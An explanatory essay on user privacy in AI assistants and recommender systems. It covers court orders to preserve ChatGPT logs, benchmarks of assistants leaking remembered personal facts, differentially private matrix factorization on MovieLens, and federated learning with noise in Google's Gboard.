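Some assistants may use memory to choose advertisements, but storing readable data on a provider's servers exposes users even if the provider shows no ads. The clearest example is the copyright case that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI in late 2023, in which the newspaper sought evidence from users' chats that ChatGPT reproduced its articles.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat output that it would otherwise have deleted. Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

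OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the news organizations. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. So for several months, an American who pressed "delete" on a chat could not count on OpenAI deleting it.

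In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Both judges rejected that offer (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*), so the sample could include conversations unrelated to the news. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). By November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright question itself (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

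According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Wang thought OpenAI hadn't shown any risk to users' privacy, because the company would remove identifying details and a protective order covered the data. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) says OpenAI ordinarily keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample of 20 million is probably no more than one in a thousand. But removing names doesn't always make a chat anonymous. Ruth's question about the job describes her father's illness, where he lives and the city she might move to, and a colleague who read it could probably work out who wrote it.

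Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data or keep it longer than necessary. Short retention helps because nobody can hand over a chat that no longer exists. But a court can also stop the deletions, as the order of May 2025 shows.

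The orders concerned chat logs, not memories, but a court could presumably demand a readable memory in the same way. An intruder could also read it. Popular Science's *How to turn off ChatGPT memory* mentions access through a stolen account or a leaked database, and Zaman and Hoque add shared family devices. Someone who broke into Ruth's account could already read years of her chats, but might prefer the memory because it puts the main facts of her life in one place.

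### Memories in the wrong place

A stored detail can also reach the wrong person through something the assistant writes, as with the letter to Ruth's new employer. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests for this, based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. It uses ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each. The model received all the facts about one person and a task, such as writing to a financial adviser to ask for a consultation. The adviser needs to know the person's income but shouldn't learn about his high blood pressure.

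The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each fact belonged in each message, from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. They kept only the cases where all the viewpoints agreed. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran every task five times, the figure reached 25.1%. The score can only rise with use, because a fact counts as leaked once the model has revealed it a single time. If a model has a 5% chance of revealing a fact in one attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. One task without a leak is therefore poor evidence of how an assistant will behave over a year.

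Across eight models, leakage over five runs ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model. But GPT-4o also included only 44% of the facts that its messages needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Telling the models to be careful with privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing. Leakage also rose as the researchers put more facts into memory, which is a reason to store less.

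The test used only ten invented people, so its leakage rate may not generalize, and GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also supplied the labels. Training may also reduce leakage considerably. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model trained to judge what suits each context had leakage below 5% on the same test after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before the training.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder problem, in which a memory from one part of a user's life turns up in an answer about another. Only the user sees the answer, so no one else learns anything unless she shares it. Each of 18 models answered every question three times, and failed a question if any answer used a memory inappropriately. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The researchers had searched for questions that make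 models fail, so these are not rates for everyday use.

They also tried giving the models only memories that resembled the question. With a strict enough filter, the average rate of inappropriate use fell from 50% to zero, but the models failed to make full use of relevant memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. Using a second language model to choose the memories was a better compromise. It cut inappropriate use to 31%, while failures to make full use of relevant memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

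### How much the user's controls help

The main argument for memory is that conversations make more sense with it. Without it, Ruth would have to explain her father's illness every time she asked about work, travel or money. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks what to buy for "my photography setup" and gets suggestions that fit the camera they already own. The newer system also updates its notes over time, so a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. This would help avoid the outdated profiles that are a problem with simpler methods.

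OpenAI also lets users read, correct or delete the memory summary, or switch memory off. A temporary chat creates no memories unless the user saves it. Participants in the two studies weren't asked whether they minded the automatic entries. Someone who leaves memory on may be glad not to have to ask each time, so the 96% figure doesn't show that ChatGPT acted against anyone's wishes.

Still, most of these controls work only after the system has saved something, and only if the user notices, which can be difficult. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out details that memory can use. ChatGPT is supposed to tell users when it saves a memory, but when Zaman and Hoque tried this, the notice didn't always appear.

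Deleting information also takes some work. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up, but leaves the source in place. To remove her father's diagnosis completely, Ruth would have to delete the saved memory, every chat that mentions it and any hospital letter she had uploaded. If the hospital emails her, she would also have to disconnect Gmail. Switching memory off leaves all her past chats on the server, and if she switches it on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from them.

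The controls therefore give users considerable say over whether the assistant has a memory and what stays in it, but very little over what goes into it. Zaman and Hoque propose showing a notice in the chat whenever the system saves a health detail, with a button to undo the save, and adding separate switches for subjects such as health and money. Dash and colleagues suggest rewording a question before the user sends it.

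Asking users first would have required few approval requests under the older system, although the usual objection is that constant requests would annoy them. The two studies found averages of about 32 and 9 entries per user, over months or years of use. Approval would be harder to build into the new system, which revises its summary continually, but a more cautious default is possible. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the new memory stays off until an administrator makes it available, and OpenAI tells those customers not to enter patients' health information while using it.

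## How much accuracy do recommenders lose when they protect their users' data?

An assistant's memory settings affect what it keeps about one user, but they don't protect the people whose data the provider used to build the part of the system that all users share. Differential privacy can protect those people by adding noise, which makes the system less accurate. Researchers have been adding noise to recommenders since 2009, and they can check how much accuracy is lost against millions of stored film ratings.

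### Users and films as lists of numbers

Many recommenders use matrix factorization, which treats ratings as a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. In MovieLens 10M, a standard research dataset, about 70,000 people gave ten million ratings to more than 10,000 films, filling just over 1% of the table. To predict the missing ratings, the system gives each user and each film a vector, a short list of numbers. It multiplies each number in the user's vector by the matching number in the film's vector, then adds the products to get the predicted rating. PReF, the method that learned people's preferences from fifteen choices, does a similar calculation, with λ as the user's vector and φ as the answer's.

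A common way to find the vectors is alternating least squares. It starts with random film vectors and computes the user vectors that best fit the known ratings. Then it holds the user vectors fixed, recomputes the film vectors, and repeats. If each vector is a single number, a user's number is

u = (r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + …) / (c + v₁² + v₂² + …)

Here r₁, r₂, … are her ratings, and v₁, v₂, … are the numbers for the films she rated. The constant c, the regularizer, keeps the system from relying too heavily on a few ratings.

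Suppose Ruth gave 2 stars to a film whose number is 1, and 4 stars to a film whose number is 2. With a regularizer of 1, her number is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 10/6, or about 1.67. Her predicted rating for a third film, whose number is 1.5, is then 1.67 × 1.5 = 2.5 stars. Without the regularizer, her number would be 2, which fits both ratings exactly, and the predicted rating would be 3 stars.

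The film vectors are the shared part of this system and Ruth's vector is the personal part.

### Why Ruth's own recommendations need an exemption

Film vectors can leak users' ratings. If only a few people have rated a film, one new rating shifts its vector noticeably. Another user might then work out what someone else has rated by watching how his own recommendations change.

Ordinary differential privacy would prevent this, but it would also make Ruth's own recommendations useless, because they could hardly depend on her ratings either. Suppose a system with none of her ratings would recommend an obscure documentary to her 1 time in 1,000. With her ratings, at ε = 1 and ignoring δ, it could recommend it at most 2.7 times in 1,000, even if all her ratings were evidence that she would love it.

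Joint differential privacy exempts the output that goes to Ruth herself. Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, define it as follows. Let D be everyone's data, D₋ᵢ the same data without user i, and A₋ᵢ everything the system gives to people other than user i. For every user i and every set S of possible results,

P[A₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A₋ᵢ(D₋ᵢ) ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with D and D₋ᵢ swapped. Other people's recommendations can therefore depend only slightly on Ruth's ratings, while hers can depend on them completely. Curmei, Krichene and colleagues (2023), in *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features*, point out that this protects her even if all the other users pool what they receive. It doesn't cover what she reveals by showing somebody her own recommendations.

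### How private alternating least squares works

Chien and colleagues' method keeps the two alternating steps but treats them differently. The system computes each user's vector from that user's own ratings with the formula above, and adds no noise. A film's vector depends on many people, so that step needs protection. With one-number vectors, the film's number is

v = (sum of rating × user's number + noise) / (c + sum of squared user numbers + noise)

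Before computing the two sums, the system limits how much any one person can affect them. It clips the user vectors, which means shrinking any that exceed a set length, and it counts at most k ratings per person. The noise then has to hide only a limited contribution. Its scale is

σ = √(2kT(ε + ln(1/δ))) / ε

where T is the number of rounds. Every extra rating per person and every extra round therefore requires more noise. On MovieLens 10M, the best private version used at most 50 ratings per person and two rounds, while the ordinary version used all the ratings and 15 rounds.

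For Ruth, if noise changes the third film's number from 1.5 to 1.4, the film's score falls from 2.5 to 1.67 × 1.4 = 2.33. Her own number is calculated from her unaltered ratings, but noise in the numbers of the two films she rated would also shift it a little.

The size of the noise doesn't depend on how many people rated the film, so it distorts the results for rarely rated films most. Suppose every rater's number is 1, every rating is 3 stars, the regularizer is 1, and noise adds 30 to the upper sum and, for simplicity, nothing to the lower one. For a film with 10,000 ratings, the result is 30,030 / 10,001, which still rounds to 3.00. For a film with 10 ratings, it is 60 / 11 = 5.45 instead of 30 / 11 = 2.73.

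Chien and colleagues use two remedies. First, when someone has rated more than k films, the system keeps only the k that the fewest other people have rated. At ε = 10, this lowered the typical error from 0.870 to 0.854 stars. Second, the system learns vectors only for the more popular films and predicts the user's own average rating for the rest. At ε = 1 on MovieLens 10M, learning vectors for just 5% of the films, or about 530, gave the best results. The average error fell because those films had received more than half of all ratings. But the system could no longer help Ruth choose among the other 95%, because it predicted the same rating for each of them.

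### What it costs

The table gives the results on two versions of MovieLens. The researchers hid some of the films each user liked from the system, and recall is roughly the share of those hidden films that appeared among its 20 recommendations.

| Privacy budget (ε) | Typical rating error in stars (MovieLens 10M) | Recall (MovieLens 20M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.940 | 31.2% |
| 5 | 0.873 | 33.3% |
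| 10 | 0.853 | 33.7% |
| 20 | 0.837 | 34.4% |
| No privacy | 0.785 | 36.0% |

At ε = 1, the error was 20% higher than without privacy and recall was 13% lower. At ε = 10, the error was 9% higher and recall was 6% lower. The recall figure without privacy, 36.0%, is an earlier published result for ordinary alternating least squares. A more sophisticated recommender had reached 41.4%, and the private system's recall at ε = 1 was a quarter lower than that.

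Noise causes only part of the loss. When Chien and colleagues trained the ordinary version on the reduced set of ratings, without noise, its error rose from 0.785 to 0.812. Discarding ratings therefore accounts for about 40% of the extra error at ε = 10.

The smallest accuracy losses come with weak guarantees. At ε = 10, including Ruth's data could make an outcome up to about 22,000 times as likely. The guarantee covers all her ratings together, which is much harder to achieve than covering each one separately. However, Chien and colleagues chose settings such as the number of rounds by trying many on the same people's data, and their ε doesn't count the privacy lost in that search.

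A large service might do better. In Chien and colleagues' theory, which assumes among other things that people rate films at random, the limit on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε times the number of users. Ten times as many users with the same catalogue could then make up for an ε ten times smaller. The experiments are consistent with this. The error at ε = 0.8 was 0.886 on a version of the data with only the 400 most popular films, which had many more ratings per film.

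### From the Netflix Prize to 2023

Research on this problem began in earnest with the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's rating predictions. *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (Mironov and McSherry, 2009) adapted the contest's leading algorithms to differential privacy. The paper also contained the idea behind joint differential privacy, which other researchers later formalized. But at first, protecting everything a person had rated greatly reduced accuracy. In a later test on the 400 most popular MovieLens films, the paper's method predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the overall average every time.

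Chien and colleagues' method had 7% to 12% lower error on those 400 films than the best earlier private method, and it matched that method when trained on only 23% of the users. But two years later Curmei and colleagues, a team largely at Google, wrote that "a large quality gap" remained between private recommenders and ordinary ones. They blamed the noise in the film vectors, especially those of rarely rated films.

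### Four recommenders and two kinds of noise

Most of that work improved a single type of recommender. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, compared four types to see whether the accuracy lost to privacy protection depends on the design. SVD and BPR are both forms of matrix factorization. SVD predicts ratings, while BPR learns to rank items a user liked above items they didn't. NCF combines matrix factorization with a neural network. VAE is a neural network that compresses a user's history and then reconstructs it with likely additions.

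They tested each on MovieLens 1M, with about 6,000 users, and on Yelp reviews of Arizona businesses, with about 9,900. The Yelp data is much sparser. Its users had reviewed 0.24% of the businesses, while MovieLens users had rated 4.2% of the films. The main measure rated the quality of each user's top ten recommendations from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting the right items near the top.

Each recommender ran with two kinds of noise. In the central version, the provider limits the influence of each interaction at every training step, averages the results and adds noise to the average. In the local version, noise changes each user's list of liked items before training starts.

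NCF with central noise did best. At ε near 1 it lost less than 10% of its ranking quality, and on MovieLens it still scored about 0.6 at ε near 0.1. SVD and BPR lost more, with BPR scoring around 0.4 on both datasets at ε between 1 and 10. VAE was the most sensitive to noise, and on Yelp it performed poorly even without noise.

Part of the difference may come from how long each model trained. With central noise, NCF stopped improving after 8 to 18 passes through the data, whereas SVD and BPR used all 400 passes allowed. More passes require more noise for the same privacy guarantee, which is why Chien and colleagues had avoided this kind of training for matrix factorization. Adding noise also increased the computing time for training SVD on Yelp from about three days to about 137, according to Parsarad and Wagner's figures.

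Parsarad and Wagner think NCF probably scores well by favouring popular items. Noise has little effect on which items are popular because no single person determines that. Adding central noise made NCF recommend a much smaller range of items, and on Yelp its recommendations matched users' past interests worse than those of any other model. A system that recommends popular items to everyone can protect privacy with little loss of accuracy, but it does little personalizing.

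These ε values also give a weaker privacy guarantee than Chien and colleagues' do, because each covers a single interaction and the average MovieLens user in this study had 138. If the privacy losses add up, ε = 1 for each interaction allows ε = 138 for that user, which is no meaningful limit. Both datasets are small, though, and a service with millions of users might lose less accuracy at the same ε.

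All of these studies test recommenders on stored ratings. A recommended film that the user never rated counts as a miss, even if she would have enjoyed it, so the scores can't show whether people using a private recommender would notice the difference.

### Why noise on the user's side usually costs more

Joint differential privacy protects Ruth from other users but not from the provider, which can still read her ratings. Hua, Xia and Zhong's *Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* presents a recommender that hides ratings from an untrusted provider by separating the calculations on private data from those the provider runs. The simplest way to keep the true ratings from the provider is local differential privacy, in which Ruth's device alters her ratings before sending them.

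When each user adds noise to their own rating, the errors accumulate. Suppose that hiding one person's rating takes noise of about 10 stars. If the provider adds it once to the total for a film with 100 ratings, the film's average moves by about 0.1 stars. If all 100 raters add their own noise, much of it cancels out, but the total is still typically off by √100 × 10 = 100 stars, so the average moves by about 1 star. With 10,000 ratings, the error is about 0.001 stars when the provider adds the noise and 0.1 stars when the raters do. More ratings reduce the error in both cases, but much more slowly when raters add their own noise.

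Parsarad and Wagner's results only partly fit this explanation. Central noise generally gave better rankings at ε of 1 or more. But local noise did better in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset: SVD on both datasets, BPR on Yelp and VAE on MovieLens. They warn that the same ε may not give the same protection in the two methods, so these four cases don't show that local noise loses less accuracy for the same protection.

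Researchers can also underestimate the accuracy lost to local noise because of how they simulate it. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias*, Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2024) kept each liked film on a user's list with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and added a film the user hadn't liked with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, these are 73% and 27%. Their version of MovieLens has 3,533 films, and the average user likes 95. If they had applied the second probability to every film the user hadn't liked, the list would contain about 70 real likes and more than 900 false ones. To save computation, they applied it to only one such film per liked film, which leaves about 70 real likes and 26 false ones.

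The shorter list is far more useful to a recommender, but it also reveals far more about the user. Anyone who reads it can be about 73% sure that the user really liked a given film on it. Strict local privacy would therefore probably reduce accuracy more than this experiment suggests.

The accuracy losses were still large. At ε = 0.1, recall for three modern recommenders fell by at least 37% on MovieLens, 48% on a dataset of music listening and 57% on one of grocery purchases. The grocery shoppers had the shortest histories, with 22 purchases on average, so there was less real data to outweigh the noise.

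At ε = 1, more than half of the average user's ten recommendations differed from those made without noise. Even at ε = 5, where the method changes less than 1% of the likes, the lists differed considerably, so some of the change probably comes from retraining the model rather than from the noise.

In a newer paper, *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026) tested what the noise protects. They replaced some of each user's ratings with random ratings of random films, then trained one model to predict ratings and another to guess each user's gender from the altered data. Guessing gender at random would score 50% on their measure. The results are for MovieLens 1M.

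| Privacy budget (ε) | Average rating error in stars | Accuracy of guessing gender |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.686 | 74.3% |
| 3 | 0.699 | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.703 | 73.9% |
| 1 | 0.722 | 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.757 | 71.8% |

At ε = 0.1, the method replaces nearly half of all ratings. This raised the recommender's error by only 10%, but it barely reduced the attacker's ability to infer users' gender. The method alters each rating separately, and an attacker can learn a lot about a person's gender from a hundred ratings together, even though one rating gives away almost nothing.

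The researchers had more success when they added noise only to the ratings most typical of the user's gender. The attack was least accurate when they protected 70% of each user's ratings this way, and more accurate when they protected all of them. Replacing a woman's most typically female choices leaves a fairly neutral profile, but also replacing her typically male choices makes it look more female again. Targeting ratings this way reduced the recommender's accuracy no more than protecting the same number at random.

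However, the system has to know people's gender before it can work out which ratings are typical. The other 30% of ratings have no formal protection, and a different attacker might look for religion or illness instead. On a second dataset, of book ratings, the error fell by 37% at ε = 2 but rose by 28% at ε = 0.1. These results are erratic, so the film results are a safer guide.

The two experiments used the same kind of noise on versions of the same film data, but at ε = 0.1 the loss was 10% in one and at least 37% in the other. They used different models and also measured accuracy differently. Most ratings fall within a narrow range, so a system can predict them fairly well while knowing little about the user. Picking ten films that someone will like out of thousands is harder, and closer to what a recommender actually does.

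### Who loses most

Noise hides patterns that depend on only a few people, such as unusual tastes. Parsarad and Wagner grouped users by the share of items in their history that were among the 20% most popular. That share was less than half for niche users and more than 85% for "blockbuster" users. Niche users had the lowest ranking quality with every model and dataset. With NCF and central noise, their rankings scored about 0.4 on MovieLens and 0.3 on Yelp, while those for users with mixed tastes scored up to about 0.7.

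It is less clear how much of this gap privacy causes. Parsarad and Wagner write that SVD and BPR lost more accuracy for niche users. But in their results, niche users' scores soon stopped improving as ε rose, so weaker privacy would have helped these users little. Ordinary recommenders also serve them badly. Similarly, almost all of the gain in overall scores under weaker privacy came from popular items.

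The 2024 study by Müllner and colleagues gives stronger evidence that noise itself makes recommendations worse for users with unusual tastes. With one of the three models on MovieLens and no noise, the fifth of users with the most unusual tastes got recommendations that were 42% more popular than the items they had chosen themselves. At ε = 1, the gap was 116%. For the fifth with the most mainstream tastes, it grew only from 53% to 73%. Most other combinations of model and dataset showed the same pattern, although one model showed the opposite on the music data.

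Some of this loss is avoidable. In *Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew*, Krichene, Jain and colleagues (2023) divide each person's privacy budget among the films they have rated. An equal division wastes much of the budget on popular films, which already have plenty of data. In MovieLens 20M, the top 10% of films account for 86% of the ratings. In one version of their theory, the best weight for a film is proportional to 1/√n, where n is its number of ratings, so a film with 100 ratings gets ten times the weight of one with 10,000. In tests at ε = 1, this approach improved predictions over the best earlier method for all but the most popular fifth of films. The most popular films can lose some accuracy, so using it requires deciding whose recommendations to prioritize.

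Public information also helps, because it needs no added noise. Curmei and colleagues added facts about each film's genre, subject and cast from Wikidata, a free online database. If few people have rated a film, the system can still learn something about it from other films with the same actors. They also tested treating the ratings of up to 70,000 people as public. At strict privacy levels, such additions closed up to 60% of the accuracy gap between the private system and the ordinary one.

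The public ratings helped most overall, but the Wikidata facts helped most with rarely rated films. About 90% of the public ratings were for popular films, compared with 37% of the Wikidata entries. Xin and Jaakkola had earlier shown in *Controlling privacy in recommender systems* that a moderate number of people sharing their ratings openly is enough for reasonable accuracy. A service could therefore ask for volunteers instead of collecting everyone's ratings in readable form. But niche users will gain little if few volunteers have unusual tastes.

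### What film ratings can and cannot say about values

Film ratings carry some information about the people who give them. Parsarad and Wagner cite research that inferred age, occupation and political orientation from the items people had chosen. That is a reason to protect ratings, but it doesn't make them a good measure of values. Ruth might admire the acting in a film about a woman who leaves her family for a career, and give it five stars for that reason. An adviser couldn't infer from that rating what Ruth would do in the same position.

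None of these experiments tested advice, and a loss of 0.15 stars can't be converted into an amount of bad advice. But the provider of a system like PReF could divide the work the same way, adding noise when it learns the shared φ from many people and none when it computes Ruth's λ from her own answers. A questionnaire like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's needs no noise for the profile itself, because the 19 numbers depend only on her own ratings.

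The accuracy lost in the shared part would depend on how many people contribute and how much there is to learn. PRISM has ratings from about 1,500 people, so hiding any one of them would take a lot of noise relative to the data. The survey behind IndieValueCatalog is much more promising, with about 93,000 people and only 253 questions. It is more like the 400-film version of MovieLens, where privacy protection reduced accuracy less, than the full catalogue. A system might therefore learn which values commonly go together with only a modest loss of accuracy.

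Uncommon combinations of values would be harder to learn, for the same reason rarely rated films are. If Ruth belonged to a small religious community with strong views on caring for parents, noise strong enough to hide any one member could also hide much of what the members have in common. The system would then fill the gaps in her profile with the majority's values. That mistake could affect whether she moves away from her father, which matters more than a poor film recommendation.

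## Can a model learn from many people without collecting their data?

Even with joint differential privacy, a recommender's provider reads every rating Ruth gives. Federated learning can build the shared part of a system without that access, because the training happens on users' phones. Google and Apple have used the method for years in keyboards and voice assistants, so the evidence comes from real users as well as stored datasets.

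### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, comes from a team at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, divide training into rounds:

1. The server picks a random group of phones.
2. It sends them the current model.
3. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually for several steps.
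4. Each phone returns its new version, or just the difference from the old one.
5. The server averages the versions, counting phones with more examples more heavily, and starts the next round with the result.

If phone k has nₖ examples and returns the value wₖ for one of the model's weights, the new weight is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Suppose a weight starts at 0.3, and three phones with 10, 30 and 60 examples return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new weight is (10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.44. A real model has millions of weights, and the server averages each one the same way.

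How well an average of separately trained models performs can depend on their starting weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two models that recognize handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random weights, but did better than either model when they had started from the same weights. This is why every phone in a round begins with the same model.

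The main bottleneck is sending models back and forth, since phones have slow connections and usually take part only while charging and on wifi. When each phone trained for several steps before returning its model, training took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging after every step.

### What the returned changes give away

The changes to a model's weights can reveal the data it was trained on. A keyboard model learns to predict the next word, so training it on Ruth's messages makes it more likely to predict the words she typed and less likely to predict others. Anyone who has both the model her phone received and the one it returned can compare them and see which words became more likely. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged this risk for simple models in a footnote.

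Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tested whether the changes training makes to a model reveal the text it was trained on. They used the model that Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, used to suggest the next word. They took it out of the app and trained it on text messages from a research collection. When they trained it on the sentence "learning online is not so private", they could identify those six words and no others, out of a dictionary of 9,502, from the changes to the model. They could still recover words accurately after training on up to 256 sentences at once, and could often reconstruct the word order too. Adding noise on the phone gave little protection until there was enough to spoil the model.

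The attacker needs a single phone's changes, which the server has and an outsider normally doesn't. The attack also can't recover words missing from the dictionary, such as unusual names. But "dad", "dementia" and "hospital" would probably be enough to expose Ruth's situation.

Ratings can leak more directly. In a federated version of matrix factorization, Ruth's phone keeps her own vector and returns changes to the film vectors. If it simply returns the changes her ratings produce, only the vectors for films she has rated will change, so the update reveals which films she has watched.

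### Hiding one phone among many

The server needs only the average of the phones' changes, so it doesn't need to read any single phone's. For this purpose, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed secure aggregation, which gives the server only the total.

Suppose two phones hold the numbers 2 and 5, and they agree on a secret random number, 10. The first phone adds it and sends 2 + 10 = 12. The second subtracts it and sends 5 − 10 = −5. The server adds 12 and −5 and gets 7, the total of 2 and 5. It cannot work out the 2 from the 12, because a phone holding 4 would have sent the same 12 if the secret number had been 8. In practice, the phones round their changes to whole numbers and use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that every value a phone could send is equally likely, whatever number it holds.

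With only two phones, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. With thousands, that no longer works.

Suliman and Leith object that secure aggregation still depends on the company's honesty. The phones have to know that the other participants are real, and if the same company runs the training server and the system that vouches for each phone, it could invent all the participants except one. They also cite research in which a dishonest server recovered individual changes by sending different models to different phones. Secure aggregation therefore protects Ruth from a provider that follows the protocol but inspects what it receives, and from anyone who later breaks into the server, but it protects her less well from a provider that sets out to cheat.

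Even a correctly computed total can reveal one person's data. If one person among thousands typed an unusual phrase many times, the finished model may memorize it, and everyone receives the model.

### Where the noise goes in

Differential privacy deals with this last problem, in two steps. First, each phone shrinks its change if it exceeds a set limit. Then the server adds noise to the total before it updates the model:

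new weight = old weight + (sum of limited changes + noise) / number of phones

In the earlier example, the weight started at 0.3, so the three phones' changes were −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. A limit of 0.15 reduces the last change to +0.15. This version counts every phone equally, however much its owner types, so the average change is 0.05 and the new weight is 0.35 before noise is added.

Google usually set the noise for Gboard at about seven times the limit, which makes the noise about 1 in this example. Divided among three phones, that noise would typically shift the weight by 0.35, enough to ruin it. But each Gboard round combined at least 6,500 phones, which reduces the shift to less than 0.0002. The method also links the noise in successive rounds so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024, *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*).

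When the server adds the noise, users have to trust it to do so. To avoid this, each phone can add a small share of the noise before masking its contribution. If 10,000 phones each add noise of about 1, the total contains noise of about 100, because random errors partly cancel. Noise of 1 might not protect any phone by itself, but the masks hide individual contributions, and the server never holds a total without noise. This takes much less noise than local differential privacy, where each contribution has to be safe to read on its own.

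### Gboard from 2018 to 2026

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes an early comparison of federated training with ordinary training on collected data. A Google team trained one model on Google's servers, using 7.5 billion sentences that users had agreed to share. The team trained another model of the same kind on 1.5 million phones, using 600 million sentences, in 3,000 rounds that took four to five days in total.

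In live use, the federated model's top suggestion matched what the user typed 5.82% of the times it appeared, compared with 5.76% for the server-trained model and 5.24% for the older system. Users clicked on suggestions from the two new models equally often. Leaving the text on the phones therefore didn't make Gboard's suggestions worse, and may have made them slightly better. The Google team thinks this is because the phones held better data. They stored full text from all apps, while the shared sentences were short snippets from Google's own apps. However, this version added no noise, and the team acknowledged that users had to trust the server not to inspect individual uploads.

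Google later added formal privacy guarantees. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than twenty models trained with noise. For seven that rank candidate words as people type, ε ranged from 5.1 to 9.6. In live tests, users changed 0.7% to 2.0% fewer words and typed up to 0.8% faster.

Those gains don't measure how much the noise hurt performance. The next-word model for US English is a better test because it replaced a neural network trained without noise. Users picked its suggestions 0.39% less often, but its accuracy was 0.11% higher. In Brazil and India, the private models did slightly better on both measures. The private models were first trained on public web pages, which may have made up for some of the damage from noise. Any remaining loss was too small to matter to someone typing a message.

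The guarantee covers everything on a phone, not just single messages. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu describes guarantees at ε = 10 as reasonable and at ε = 1 as strong. Gboard's models were closer to ε = 10. Each guarantee covers only one model, so users whose phones help train several lose more privacy.

Speakers of languages with fewer phones got weaker privacy protection. The highest ε was for European Portuguese, with an estimated 830,000 phones, and the lowest was for Russian, with 6.6 million. When there are fewer phones, each one has to take part in training more often. The Portuguese model could use the same phone up to seven times, and the Russian model up to three. Private recommenders have a similar problem with rarely rated films, but they lose accuracy rather than privacy.

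Only two of the 2023 models also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy. Its system diagram still describes the server as trusted.

Google has also reduced how much its models need to learn from users. Xu and Zhang had a large language model invent phone conversations without seeing any user's text, then trained keyboard models on them before using any user data. At that stage, the models' next-word accuracy was 22.8% better than that of models trained on web pages. Real user data still improved the models significantly, and Xu and Zhang call it critical for the versions Google releases.

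### Google's new system sends the data after all

Federated learning is best known for keeping training data on people's phones, but the newest version of Gboard's training no longer does this. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones upload the data itself in encrypted form. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log that lists which programs may process the data. A key service then releases the decryption keys only to those programs, which run in trusted execution environments on Google's servers. The programs train the model, add the noise and output only the result. The keys expire after a set time.

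Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it published in 2024 that is based on users' control over their data. It would not qualify under the older definition, which is based on where the computation happens. Whether it is better for privacy depends on whether one trusts the phone or the server hardware more.

When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days contributed. Many of the rest never received a task, and others were interrupted, for instance because someone unplugged the phone. The new system gathered data from 17.8 million phones in about six days. Because all the uploads in the new system arrive before training starts, the program can also space out each phone's contributions evenly, which reduces the noise it needs to add.

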